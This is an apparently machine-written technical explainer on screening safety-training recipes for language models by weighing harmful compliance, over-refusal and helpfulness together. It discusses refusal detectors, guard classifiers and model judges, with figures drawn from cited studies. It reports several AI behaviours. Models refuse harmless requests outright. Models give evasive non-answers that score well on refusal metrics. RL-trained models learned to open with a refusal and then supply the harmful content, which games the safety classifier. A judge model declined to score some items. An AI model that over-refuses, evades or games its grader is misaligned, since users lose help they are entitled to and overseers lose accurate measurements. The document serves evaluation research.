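# Screening safety training recipes on harmful compliance, over-refusal and helpfulness at once

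## Safety recipes, their competing objectives and the basic search methods

Developers use safety training to teach a language model to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive help while still answering everything else. There are many ways to do this, and developers can't tell without testing which one will suit a given model. They therefore train and test many candidates using little compute, then use more only on the few that look promising. This first round of training and testing is called a *screen*.

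A model can do very well on a safety test by refusing nearly every request, harmful or not. This *blanket refusal* prevents useful help as well as dangerous help, so a developer who screens on a safety score alone will tend to pick useless models. To avoid this, the developer has to compare candidates on several measurements at once. The methods for doing so come mostly from hyperparameter optimisation, the branch of machine learning that automates the choice of training settings.

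### What a recipe contains

Post-training turns a pre-trained model, which continues text, into an assistant. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting which data a model saw in training, describes three methods that current pipelines typically combine. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the responses a developer wants for a set of prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) usually comes next. It uses triplets of a prompt, a preferred response and a worse one, and raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

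The data and rewards are what make these general methods safety training. Usually, the training data consists of harmful prompts with refusals as the target. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) report also addresses over-refusal. Its reward model is trained on preference pairs. For harmful prompts, the preferred response is a safe one over an unsafe one, and for harmless prompts, it is a normal answer over a refusal. NVIDIA generated the refusals to harmless prompts from templates.

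A *recipe* is one full specification of a safety training run: data mixture, weights between the parts of the loss, learning rate, number of steps, and method. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage that covers writing and instruction following as well as safety. It uses over 100,000 preference pairs, a single pass through the data, a learning rate of 0.000001 that decays along a cosine curve, and a value of 0.1 for β, the setting that controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The team also compared refusals by human writers with refusals that the model itself produced under a special system prompt, and chose the model's own. Five such choices with five options each give 3,125 possible recipes.

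The weight between loss terms deserves a closer look, because it bears most directly on refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training loss as

loss = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless requests),

with α between 0 and 1. To see what α does, they took harmful training prompts and had GPT-4o strip out the harmful intent while keeping the rest. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one legally. An "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which rarely refuses anything, turned down 3.63% of these harmless prompts before safety training. After supervised fine-tuning with α = 1 it turned down all of them, and with α = 0.2 it still turned down 71.37%. The model had learned to refuse the harmless wording around the harmful requests, and a lower weight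 only partly undid that.

### Harmful compliance, over-refusal and helpfulness

Three measurements matter here. The *harmful compliance rate* is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives harmful help:

harmful compliance rate = (harmful requests that get harmful help) / (all harmful requests tested).

Much of the literature calls this the attack success rate. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Lower is better for both.

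*Helpfulness* is how well the model does what people legitimately ask of it. It has to be measured separately from over-refusal, because a model that answers every harmless question with nonsense has an over-refusal rate of zero. A common benchmark is MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn tasks on which another language model grades the answers from 1 (worst) to 10 (best).

Xue and colleagues found that safety training can sharply reduce harmful compliance while making a model refuse harmless requests. They fine-tuned the uncensored Llama 3 model on harmful prompts paired with refusals, plus about 22,000 ordinary instruction examples from the Alpaca dataset to keep it useful. Harmful compliance on the SorryBench test fell from 85.71% to 1.36%, but the model now refused 95.75% of grade-school maths problems, where it had refused none before, and 99.1% of a set of SQL questions. When they replaced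 the Alpaca examples with 248 harmless prompts derived from the harmful ones, harmful compliance was 7.95% and the model refused 0.99% of the maths problems. Ranking the two runs on SorryBench alone would favour the first, even though it refused nearly all the maths problems. All of these figures come from searching responses for refusal phrases, which is a crude method.

Adding the measurements together can give opposite failures almost the same score. The paper's summary score for this experiment works out as the average harmful compliance rate plus the average over-refusal rate. It is 89.95 for the original model, which complies with nearly everything, and 90.04 for the Alpaca-trained one, which refuses nearly everything.

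### How much ordinary settings matter

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, COLM 2025) gives evidence that learning rates and batch sizes affect safety, as well as data and loss weights. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a safe chat model, even on harmless data, can weaken its refusals. Kim and colleagues asked how much of this damage comes from poor training settings.

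One study fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions and responses, and then asked it 520 harmful questions. With the usual training settings, 83 of the 520 responses (15.96%) were unsafe. The study then varied the batch size, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the gradient accumulation (how many batches the optimiser combines before each update). The best combination reduced unsafe responses to 24 (4.62%) without adding any safety examples, and the MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 4.46 to 4.89.

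Their explanation is that gentler updates keep the weights near the starting point, where the refusals still work. Two checks support this. Across their runs, models whose weights had moved further gave more unsafe responses, and when they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared well before general ability did. The choice of data also mattered, since fine-tuning on a similar-sized sample of a different instruction set, ORCA, produced no unsafe responses.

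This improvement probably comes with a tradeoff. Kim and colleagues also scored the models on the harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a test built around attempts to talk models out of refusing, and the tuned settings did worse on those prompts for every model in the comparison.

| Model | Unsafe responses, usual settings (%) | Unsafe responses, best-tuned (%) | Harmless-prompt score, usual settings | Harmless-prompt score, best-tuned |
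|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 15.96 | 4.62 | 80.48 | 74.76 |
| Qwen 3B | 63.46 | 13.27 | 88.57 | 80.00 |
| Phi 3B | 49.04 | 18.27 | 82.86 | 77.62 |

A drop in that score could come from more refusals or worse answers. A developer who looked only at unsafe responses and MT-Bench would have missed the drop.

These models are small and old, and the experiment measures how well existing safety survives further training, not how well training instills it. Still, if learning rate and batch size alone can cut unsafe responses by more than two thirds, a developer can't learn much about two safety methods by comparing them at one arbitrary setting each, and needs to search for good settings. Kim and colleagues found theirs by trial and error and complain about the computation this required, even though one pass over Dolly took about 45 minutes on two graphics cards.

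### Dominance, the Pareto front and hypervolume

The following nine recipes are invented. They will serve as a running example, with two objectives to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Recipe | Harmful compliance (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 95 | on the front; a blanket refuser |
| B | 2 | 48 | on the front |
| C | 5 | 22 | on the front |
| D | 9 | 12 | on the front |
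| E | 16 | 7 | on the front |
| F | 30 | 4 | on the front |
| G | 7 | 35 | dominated by C |
| H | 14 | 20 | dominated by D |
| I | 24 | 15 | dominated by D and E |

Some comparisons here are easy. C gives less harmful help than G and also refuses fewer harmless requests, so nobody has a reason to want G. The formal version, in the notation that Schmucker, Donini and colleagues (2021) use in *Multi-objective Asynchronous Successive Halving*, assumes that lower is better on every objective. Write fᵢ(x) for the result of recipe x on objective i. Then x *dominates* y when

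fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every objective i, and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for at least one objective j.

(Helpfulness, where higher is better, enters with its sign flipped.) The *Pareto front* is the set of recipes that no other recipe dominates:

front = {x : no x′ dominates x}.

In the table, the front consists of A to F. Each step from A to F reduces refusals but increases harmful help. The definition doesn't determine whether C is better than D. That choice depends on how much harmful help a developer will accept to get fewer pointless refusals.

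It's often handy to have one number for how good a whole set of recipes is, for instance to tell whether a search is still making progress. The usual choice is *hypervolume*, and *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) gives the reason: computing it doesn't require knowing the true front, which in real problems nobody does. Pick a *reference point* r, the worst outcome that still counts. The hypervolume of a set P is the area (or volume, with three objectives) of all outcomes that are no better than some member of P and no worse than r:

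HV(P, r) = volume of {z : y ≤ z ≤ r on every objective, for some y in P}.

For a single recipe, this is a rectangle. If r is 100% on both objectives, C covers (100 − 5) × (100 − 22) = 7,410 out of a possible 10,000, while A covers 100 × 5 = 500.

The rectangles for a set of recipes overlap, and the overlap counts only once. The simplest way to add up the area for A to F is to cut it into strips along the harmful compliance axis. Only A covers the strip from 0 to 2, which has an area of 2 × 5 = 10. From 2 to 5, B has the best available over-refusal rate, which gives 3 × 52 = 156. The strips for C, D, E and F add 312, 616, 1,302 and 6,720, for a total of 9,116. The dominated recipes add nothing, and A adds only its strip of 10, though that figure depends on the reference point.

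### Successive halving

Suppose a developer has 27 recipes and cares about one score. Training all 27 in full would identify the best one but waste most of the compute, because many bad recipes look bad early. *Successive halving* reduces this waste by dropping weak candidates early. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure that gives every candidate a small budget, ranks them, keeps the top 1/η, multiplies the budget per candidate by η, and repeats until the survivors reach the full budget. Each budget level is called a *rung*. Despite the word "halving", η is often 3 rather than 2, so a third of the candidates survive each round.

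| Rung | Recipes | Budget per recipe | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

A unit of budget might be 100 training steps. With 27 starting recipes, exactly one gets the full budget. Each rung uses the same number of units, for a total of 108, compared with 27 × 27 = 729 for training every recipe in full. If the developer saves each model and resumes training where it stopped, the total falls to 81, because the nine recipes on the second rung need only two more units each and later rungs save training in the same way.

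Shorter training, a smaller model or fewer test prompts can each reduce the compute a trial needs. *Fidelity* is the general term for how close a reduced trial is to the full one.

Successive halving assumes that recipes rank in much the same order on the low rungs as on the high ones. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, states this assumption explicitly. If the recipe that would eventually win starts slowly, it is permanently eliminated on the first rung. Hyperband addresses this by running several rounds of successive halving with different starting budgets, from very small ones up to the full budget, so that some candidates get a longer first trial. This takes more compute, but it protects against a first rung that is too short to be informative.

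All the recipes on a rung also have to finish before they can be ranked, so one slow run leaves the other machines idle. ASHA, an asynchronous version by Li and colleagues, avoids this wait by promoting a recipe as soon as it is in the top 1/η of the results so far. They estimate that the number of recipes promoted by mistake is roughly the square root of the number on the first rung, or about five out of 27, so the fraction shrinks as the search grows.

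### Bayesian optimisation

Successive halving, in its basic form, draws recipes at random and saves compute by stopping most of them early, whereas *Bayesian optimisation* saves compute by choosing more carefully which recipes to try. It starts with a handful of trials and fits a *surrogate model* to them, a cheap statistical model that predicts the result of any untried recipe and how uncertain that prediction is. An *acquisition function* combines the prediction and uncertainty into a score for each candidate. The developer runs the candidate with the best score, adds the result to the surrogate's data, and repeats the process. When lower results are better, one common acquisition function is −(predicted result) + k × (uncertainty), where a larger k favours more uncertain recipes. Suppose the surrogate predicts 6% harmful compliance for one recipe, give or take 1 percentage point, and 8%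 for another, give or take 4. With k = 1 the scores are −5 and −4, so the developer runs the second recipe next. Its predicted result is worse, but it has a better chance of turning out very good. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, considers the method best suited to problems with up to about 20 continuous settings, where each trial takes hours and the budget allows at most a few hundred trials. Safety recipes fit the description of slow, limited trials fairly well, but not all their settings are continuous. Some are categories, like the training method, and others exist only when another setting has a particular value, like the β of DPO. Franceschi and colleagues note that the standard surrogate, a Gaussian process, is hard to adapt to both kinds of setting.

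### Ranking the nine recipes on safety alone

In these basic forms, both methods need a single number to rank by, and the obvious choice for a safety screen is the harmful compliance rate. This ranks the nine invented recipes in the order A, B, C, G, D, H, E, I, F. Successive halving with η = 3 keeps A, B and C after the first rung. If the order holds on the second rung, only A receives the full training budget, although it refuses 95% of harmless requests. D, with 9% harmful compliance and 12% over-refusal, is eliminated on the first rung, which has the smallest training budget. D also ranks below G, which is worse than C on both measures.

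Bayesian optimisation on the same number would probably do worse in one respect, because it also uses that number to choose what to try next. Once a few trials show that heavier weights on refusal reduce harmful compliance, the surrogate will predict that similar recipes will reduce it too, and the acquisition function will steer the search towards more recipes like A.

Ranking on over-refusal instead creates the opposite problem. F, E and D survive, and F wins even though it gives harmful help in 30% of cases. Discarding the dominated recipes does not remove A either, because no other recipe reaches 0% harmful compliance, which keeps A on the front. Removing A requires another rule, such as a *cap*, an upper limit on one objective that a recipe must meet to stay in the search. A cap of 30% on over-refusal would remove A, B and G.

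## How cheap safety tests give credit for refusing

Ranking the nine invented recipes was easy because the table gave their harmful compliance rates. A developer with 27 real recipes on the first rung has to estimate those rates from thousands of responses. That is too many to read by hand, so a program has to score them, and the simplest programs look for refusals and count every other response as harmful.

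*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that a model that refuses everything looks the same on a safety benchmark as one that refuses selectively. Even perfect scoring would therefore not tell them apart. Cheap scoring also wrongly marks down recipes whose models turn away harmful requests in unusual words or by offering something safe instead, which pushes the ranking further towards recipes that produce stock refusals.

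### Matching refusal phrases

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search responses for strings from a fixed list. HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests, comes with 31 such strings, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI", and a response that contains any of them counts as a refusal. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares this list with human labels for 200 responses from 32 models. Responses that matched were refusals 93.0% of the time, but the list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. A screen that used this list and counted every unmatched response as harmful would mislabel those refusals as failures.

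Other lists instead flag too many responses as refusals. The patterns in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) cover apologies, statements of inability, policy references and misuse warnings. They flagged half of a 200-response sample as refusals, more than human annotators did, and agreed with the human majority on 80% of responses. An early version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also relied on patterns, but the direction of its results was unstable, and they had to be rescored with a model judge.

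Errors of this size matter more because they affect some recipes more than others. The detector responds to wording, and different recipes teach different wording. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) used 256 safety examples, each with a refusal statement and a rationale. They trained the same base models on the statements alone, the rationales alone, or both, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions. When someone asks how to blow up a house, the Llama model trained only on rationales answers that this is illegal and dangerous and suggests professional help. The response is safe but contains no stock refusal.

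A larger model then judged the responses. On AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful requests, rationale-only training and the full version both led to 2% compliance. On the harmless half of XSTest, whose prompts only sound dangerous, the rationale-only model answered 71% of prompts and the full-version model answered 39%. Judging the responses with a phrase list would probably have ruled out the rationale-only recipe, even though it was the better one.

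Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, found the same error when testing their own 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese. Their phrase heuristic detected no refusal in six of 218 responses to harmful requests. When they read these six, they found that four were refusals worded differently and only one gave harmful help (they don't explain the remaining one). Counting only the harmful one, the harmful compliance rate is 0.46% rather than 2.8%.

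### Why a missing refusal is not the same as harm

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, are unusually careful about this. They report how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it refuses harmful ones, and they warn that the second figure is not a measure of harm. To find out what the non-refusals contained, two annotators read 300 responses without knowing which model had written them. Among the responses to harmful prompts, 44 lacked an effective refusal:

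| What the response did | Number |
|---|---|
| Gave harmful help | 25 |
| Refused in part but leaked some of the content | 9 |
| Was confused or irrelevant | 6 |
| Redirected the user to something safe | 4 |

Ten of the 44 were therefore not harmful at all, and the nine leaky ones are arguable. The leaky ones also show the opposite error, because the surface count apparently counted them as refusals. By the human labels, 76.7% of the harmful prompts in the audit got a refusal on the surface. If the audit had 150 harmful prompts, as the percentages suggest, 35 responses had no refusal of any kind, which equals the 44 minus the nine leaky ones.

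The gap can be much wider. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that an agent called DrugAgent refused 8.7% of harmful requests on average but gave successful harmful answers to only 1.3%. A response that doesn't refuse can still be useless to an attacker, for example because it is incomplete or technically wrong, so the refusal rate alone would wrongly suggest that DrugAgent helped with about nine requests in ten. This is a poor kind of safety, since a training recipe could also achieve it by damaging the model.

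A phrase list can thus go wrong in several ways on a single set of harmful requests:

| Response | A phrase list counts it as | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| A stock apology and nothing else | refusal | no harmful help |
| An explanation that the act is illegal, with no stock phrase | compliance | no harmful help |
| A stock apology, then the instructions | refusal | harmful help |
| Garbled text | compliance | nothing |

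The labelling scheme in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts usable harmful assistance as compliance, even if it comes with warnings or refusals. It counts repetitive or unclear responses as neither refusal nor compliance but keeps them in the denominator, so the refusal and compliance rates may not add up to 100%.

### Safety classifiers

A guard classifier is a language model trained to label a response as safe or unsafe, or as a refusal or not. It processes the whole response, so phrasing is less likely to cause a wrong label. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the open classifier WildGuard agreed with human labels on 96.3% of XSTest responses, while phrase matching agreed on 90.0%. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, a classifier trained on refusals was right 90.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the phrase list.

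Safety results depend heavily on whether a classifier measures harmfulness or compliance. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) scored the same fine-tuned models with Llama Guard 3, which detects harmful content, and with a classifier that detects compliance. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, so the models often gave safe answers without refusing. For the smallest Llama model, harmfulness fell over five passes through the data while compliance rose. A developer with only one of these classifiers would conclude that training had made the model safer or less safe, depending on which one they used.

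Classifier errors can also make a recipe look better than it is. The classifier that Zbib and colleagues used was right 88.7% of the time. On the balanced part of the audit, it underestimated refusals of harmless prompts (16.7%, versus 23.3% by human labels) and overestimated refusals of harmful ones (82.0%, versus 76.7%).

A second classifier helps less than one might hope because it can miss the same harmful responses as the first. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested several classifiers on 267 responses that humans had labelled harmful. Jev, a commercial classifier, confidently passed 30 as safe (11.2%), and the open classifiers Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard confidently missed 10.9% and 12.4%. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of Jev's 30. If their errors were independent, they would have shared about three misses.

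Lee and colleagues also used WildGuard as the reward in reinforcement learning. In one of two runs, the share of responses that WildGuard confidently passed and a second model called harmful rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Screening creates less pressure to exploit the classifier's mistakes because it only selects among recipes and doesn't train on the classifier. But when many recipes are screened, those with the best scores will still include some that benefit from these mistakes.

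Safety tests can also mistake incoherent output for harmful output. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and it began answering harmful requests with single letters. Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe. The most accurate version scored 48.74% for harmfulness, against 27.01% for the original model. The researchers attribute scores like this to lost coherence rather than lost safety. They recommend measuring perplexity (how improbable a reference model finds the text) alongside any safety score to catch incoherent output.

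### Small sets of plainly harmful prompts

Developers can also save compute by asking fewer and simpler questions. Blunt requests are a bad choice for a screen because nearly every safety recipe passes them. Kim and Kim trained Llama on seven versions of the safety responses, which differed in the parts they included, where the refusal came and how specific the rationale was. Compliance on AdvBench stayed between 2% and 4% for all seven, but the models answered from 39% to 80% of harmless XSTest prompts. A safety-only screen would have barely separated the recipes and would have missed the differences that mattered to users, which were all in how many harmless prompts the models answered.

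Low compliance with blunt requests doesn't carry over to harder ones. On HarmBench, the Llama models with statement-only, rationale-only and full training complied with 31%, 25% and 25% of requests. Across four harder test sets, the Mistral models complied with an average of 27%, 15% and 16%, in the same order. Their AdvBench rates of 5%, 4% and 1% would not have led anyone to expect such a gap between statement-only training and the other two.

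The choice of prompts can even reverse the result of a safety test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school maths. By the end of training, it was clearly safer than the original on the SORRY-Bench requests but less safe on a set they drew from BeaverTails, even though the same classifier scored both.

### Model judges

The last common option is to ask a general-purpose model to grade each response against written instructions. This judge can assess harm directly, even when a harmful response opens with an apology, and a developer can change the criteria without training anything. However, the score depends on how the developer words the instructions.

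Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how a judge's instructions affect measured safety, using one judge, Claude Sonnet 4-6, and 12 versions of the instructions that shared the same definition of harm. The judge graded the same responses under each version, one from each of six models to each of 400 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful compliance rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across versions, and rewording alone, with the structure and the judge's assigned role held fixed, could move it by 20.1 points. Large differences between models persisted, and DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under every version. But GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 swapped places between versions in 83.6% of resampled tests. Using one judge and one wording for every recipe removes the largest distortion, but the wording can still determine the order of recipes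 with similar scores.

Results also vary with the subject of the request. Zhang found swings of 39.6 points on copyright requests and none on harassment. Six judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) were better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe financial advice. Small judges can also misread long answers. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) describes a detector that combined phrase matching with a 4-billion-parameter judge. When people reread 500 of the responses it had labelled refusals, they found a substantive answer in 27.2%.

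A model used as a judge can also refuse to score an item. Menezes and colleagues used Claude to score six safety items in a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, and it declined to score two of them regardless of what the response contained. The interface returned each refusal as a normal reply rather than an error, so the software averaged the remaining four scores without a warning. This had happened in all eight of the project's evaluation files up to then. The comparison between models stayed fair because the judge skipped the same two items for every model, but it used only four items. On those four, a rival model, Tucano2-qwen, scored 9.75 out of 10 and Manacá scored 9.00, even though Tucano2-qwen had refused only 70.6% of the 218 harmful requests and Manacá had refused 97.2%.

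Dropping the responses a judge declines to score can make a comparison between recipes unfair. If the judge declines mostly when a response is vividly harmful, the worst recipe will look safer than it is. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance task while another declined none, and that rewording the instructions could change whether a judge answered. A simple remedy is to label the declined responses by hand and keep them in the count, as *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) did for the 34 of 800 responses its judge declined.

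### An accurate safety test can still pick the wrong recipe

Even if a developer fixes all of this, the ranking can still come out backwards, as the development of Manacá shows. Menezes and colleagues trained three versions on refusals of harmful requests, mixed with ordinary instruction data. Their quick tests had 16 harmful requests and 34 harmless ones.

| Version | Ordinary data in the mix (%) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
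|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 | 16 of 16 (100%) | 17 of 34 (50.0%) |
| 3 | 48.7 | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 8 of 34 (23.5%) |
| 4 | 48.3 | 15 of 16 (93.8%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |

Version 2 ranks first on safety alone, but it refuses half of the harmless requests. It beats version 4 by one response out of 16, far too small a difference to trust, and refuses 13 more harmless requests. The team chose version 4. In a later scan, they varied only the share of ordinary data, and every mix with 10% to 30% got full marks on the harmful requests. Over-refusal still differed between recipes, at 32.4% with 10% ordinary data and 5.9% with 50%.

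More test prompts don't remove the problem. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, built a dataset of 2,400 examples called Less is Safer (LIS), half of it harmful requests and half harmless ones that look harmful. They compared it with much larger datasets by fine-tuning the same model on each with the same settings, then used four safety benchmarks and five over-refusal benchmarks. Their "recall" is 100 minus the average unsafe rate, and their "precision" is 100 minus the average over-refusal rate, so higher is better for both. These are the results for Llama, in order of safety:

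| Training data | Examples | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 98.03 | 50.84 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random subset | 2,400 | 97.74 | 47.95 |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | 97.48 | 49.30 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random subset | 2,400 | 96.93 | 52.18 |
| LIS | 2,400 | 95.62 | 72.27 |
| LIS, variant selection method | 2,400 | 95.55 | 60.93 |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 89.25 | 71.48 |
| WildJailbreak, random subset | 2,400 | 82.26 | 63.17 |

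The four safest datasets are also the four worst on over-refusal. One round of successive halving that kept the top half on safety would keep exactly those four and drop LIS, which has the best precision in the table and is only 2.4 points behind TRIDENT-Edge on recall. The same four lead on safety and trail on over-refusal when the model is Qwen3.5-9B. (The over-refusal benchmarks consist of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, so a precision of 50 doesn't mean that the model refuses half of everyday requests.)

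The TRIDENT datasets contain no harmless lookalikes, which seems to explain most of the gap. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on 2,400 safety examples alone, recall was 97.91 and precision was 43.52. With only harmless lookalikes, recall fell to 72.60 and precision rose to 81.89. Screening on either number alone would rank one of these single-type recipes above the mixture of both.

### Evasive answers

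Measuring over-refusal as well catches a model that refuses everything, but it can miss one that avoids refusing and still doesn't help. Such a model might answer an easier question, list general considerations, or surround a token answer with warnings. If the test detects refusals by matching a list of phrases, it counts these answers to harmless requests as compliance. The same kind of answer to a harmful request is harmless, so the recipe does well on both measures.

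Suppose the nine invented recipes are joined by a tenth, J, which answers almost everything evasively. It has 1% harmful compliance and 2% measured over-refusal. J dominates recipes B through I, but not A, which refuses everything and has 0% harmful compliance. With the reference point at 100% on both objectives, J alone has a hypervolume of 99 × 98 = 9,702, compared with 9,116 for the whole earlier front. Any search on those two objectives would therefore strongly favor J.

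Better labels narrow the gap. OR-Bench, another over-refusal test, has a class for indirect refusals, which offer alternatives without answering the question, and *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts these as refusals. *Blind Refusal* (2026) separates helping from deflecting, which means writing at length without helping. Kim and Kim told their judge to look for "pseudo-compliance", meaning partial refusals and overcautious answers, and its labels agreed well with human ones. The grading prompt in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a scale from 0 for a full, direct answer to 10 for a moralising refusal, with 4 for answering a safer version of the question and 5 for answering around the original question.

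None of these labels measures the quality of the answers a model gives. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) even has a category for compliant but unhelpful responses, and counts them as desirable when it computes over-refusal. That is reasonable for an over-refusal rate, but it means that only the helpfulness score measures answer quality.

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that this third measurement is necessary. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rewarding it for responding harmlessly to harmful prompts and for not refusing the other prompts, regardless of whether its answers were useful. They then repeated the training with a helpfulness score added. Each cell below gives the results of two runs.

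| Measurement (%) | Original model | Without helpfulness reward | With helpfulness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, HarmBench | 28.7 | 4.0 / 15.3 | 1.7 / 3.3 |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 8.0 | 6.0 / 7.2 | 6.8 / 8.0 |
| Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | 28.7 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 42.8 / 22.9 |
| Wins against the original, AlpacaEval | 50 | 22.7 / 34.1 | 59.4 / 53.2 |

Both runs trained without the helpfulness reward did better than the original model on harmful compliance and on both over-refusal tests. But when another model compared their answers to 805 ordinary instructions with the original model's, they won only 22.7% and 34.1% of the time. Evasive answers can lose such comparisons, but so can terse or careless ones, and a screen that measures only harmful compliance and over-refusal would miss all three.

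With the helpfulness reward, the model's answers beat the original model's slightly more often than not, but over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard rose to 42.8% in one run. Helpfulness and over-refusal therefore need separate tests. Ordinary instructions rarely look dangerous, so a model can answer them well and still refuse any request that does.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's safe-completion training, in which the reward penalises unsafe output by severity and gives credit for indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative to a dangerous request. A test that counts refusals would give a model trained this way a lower score for offering the indirect help its developers wanted.

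### The least a cheap screen must measure

A screen needs separate scores for harmful compliance, over-refusal and helpfulness for every recipe. The harmful compliance score has to depend on what the response gives the user, whether or not it begins with an apology, and the requests have to be hard enough that recipes differ on them. The over-refusal test should include harmless prompts that look dangerous and count indirect refusals. The helpfulness test should use ordinary requests. The screen should use the same prompts, judge and instructions for every recipe, and responses that are garbled or that the judge declines to score should count toward the total under their own label.

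The extra scoring need not cost much. Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 responses with Jev for 14 US cents. Generating the responses accounts for most of the added cost, and a developer can offset some of that by reading a few, as Menezes and colleagues did with their six.

*JudgeSense* recommends that benchmark publishers first report what a method with no understanding would score. For this screen, that means adding two fake recipes. One returns the same refusal to every prompt and should fail on over-refusal and helpfulness. The other always returns the same vague paragraph about there being many factors to consider and should fail on helpfulness. If either survives the first rung, the screen will also pass real recipes of that kind.

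## How short training runs mislead the screen

Developers can save compute in a screen by asking fewer test questions or scoring the answers crudely. They can also save it on training, by using fewer steps, less data, a smaller model, or an *adapter* (a small set of added weights that they train while leaving the original model unchanged). These training shortcuts all produce a different model from the one the full run would produce, so a reduced run is useful only to the extent that it ranks the recipes in the same order as full runs would.

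### Rank correlation

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank n recipes by their cheap results and again by their full results, and write dᵢ for the difference between recipe i's two ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all dᵢ²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Kendall's τ is instead the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

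Take five of the invented recipes and rank them on over-refusal after a full run and after two different short runs.

| Recipe | Full run (%) | Short run X (%) | Short run Y (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| E | 7 | 15 | 11 |
| D | 12 | 31 | 24 |
| C | 22 | 27 | 33 |
| B | 48 | 52 | 55 |

X swaps C and D, so two recipes are off by one rank each and ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. Nine of the ten pairs keep their order, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Y swaps E and F, which gives the same values. But if only one recipe goes on to the next rung, X promotes the right one and Y doesn't.

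Rank correlation also ignores absolute levels, which are all that a cap depends on. If every recipe's figure were 20 points higher after a short run than after full training, ρ would be 1, but applying a 25% cap to the short-run figures would keep only F, even though four of the five recipes meet the cap after full training.

### Refusal-only data looks good for a few steps

Zbib and colleagues trained five models only on refusals and tested copies saved during training on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful ones.

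| Model | Step 0 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 30 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.3 / 86.0 | 30.0 / 92.3 | 99.9 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Fanar 9B | 29.2 / 74.6 | 46.3 / 87.5 | 96.0 / 99.9 | 96.8 / 100 | 96.8 / 100 | 97.1 / 100 |
| Llama 8B | 10.4 / 79.9 | 26.5 / 92.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen 3B | 9.5 / 71.0 | 9.5 / 72.3 | 15.7 / 85.2 | 37.8 / 95.7 | 82.8 / 100 | 93.7 / 100 |
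| Qwen 7B | 8.2 / 70.0 | 9.4 / 74.2 | 18.4 / 92.0 | 65.6 / 99.7 | 85.4 / 99.8 | 94.9 / 100 |

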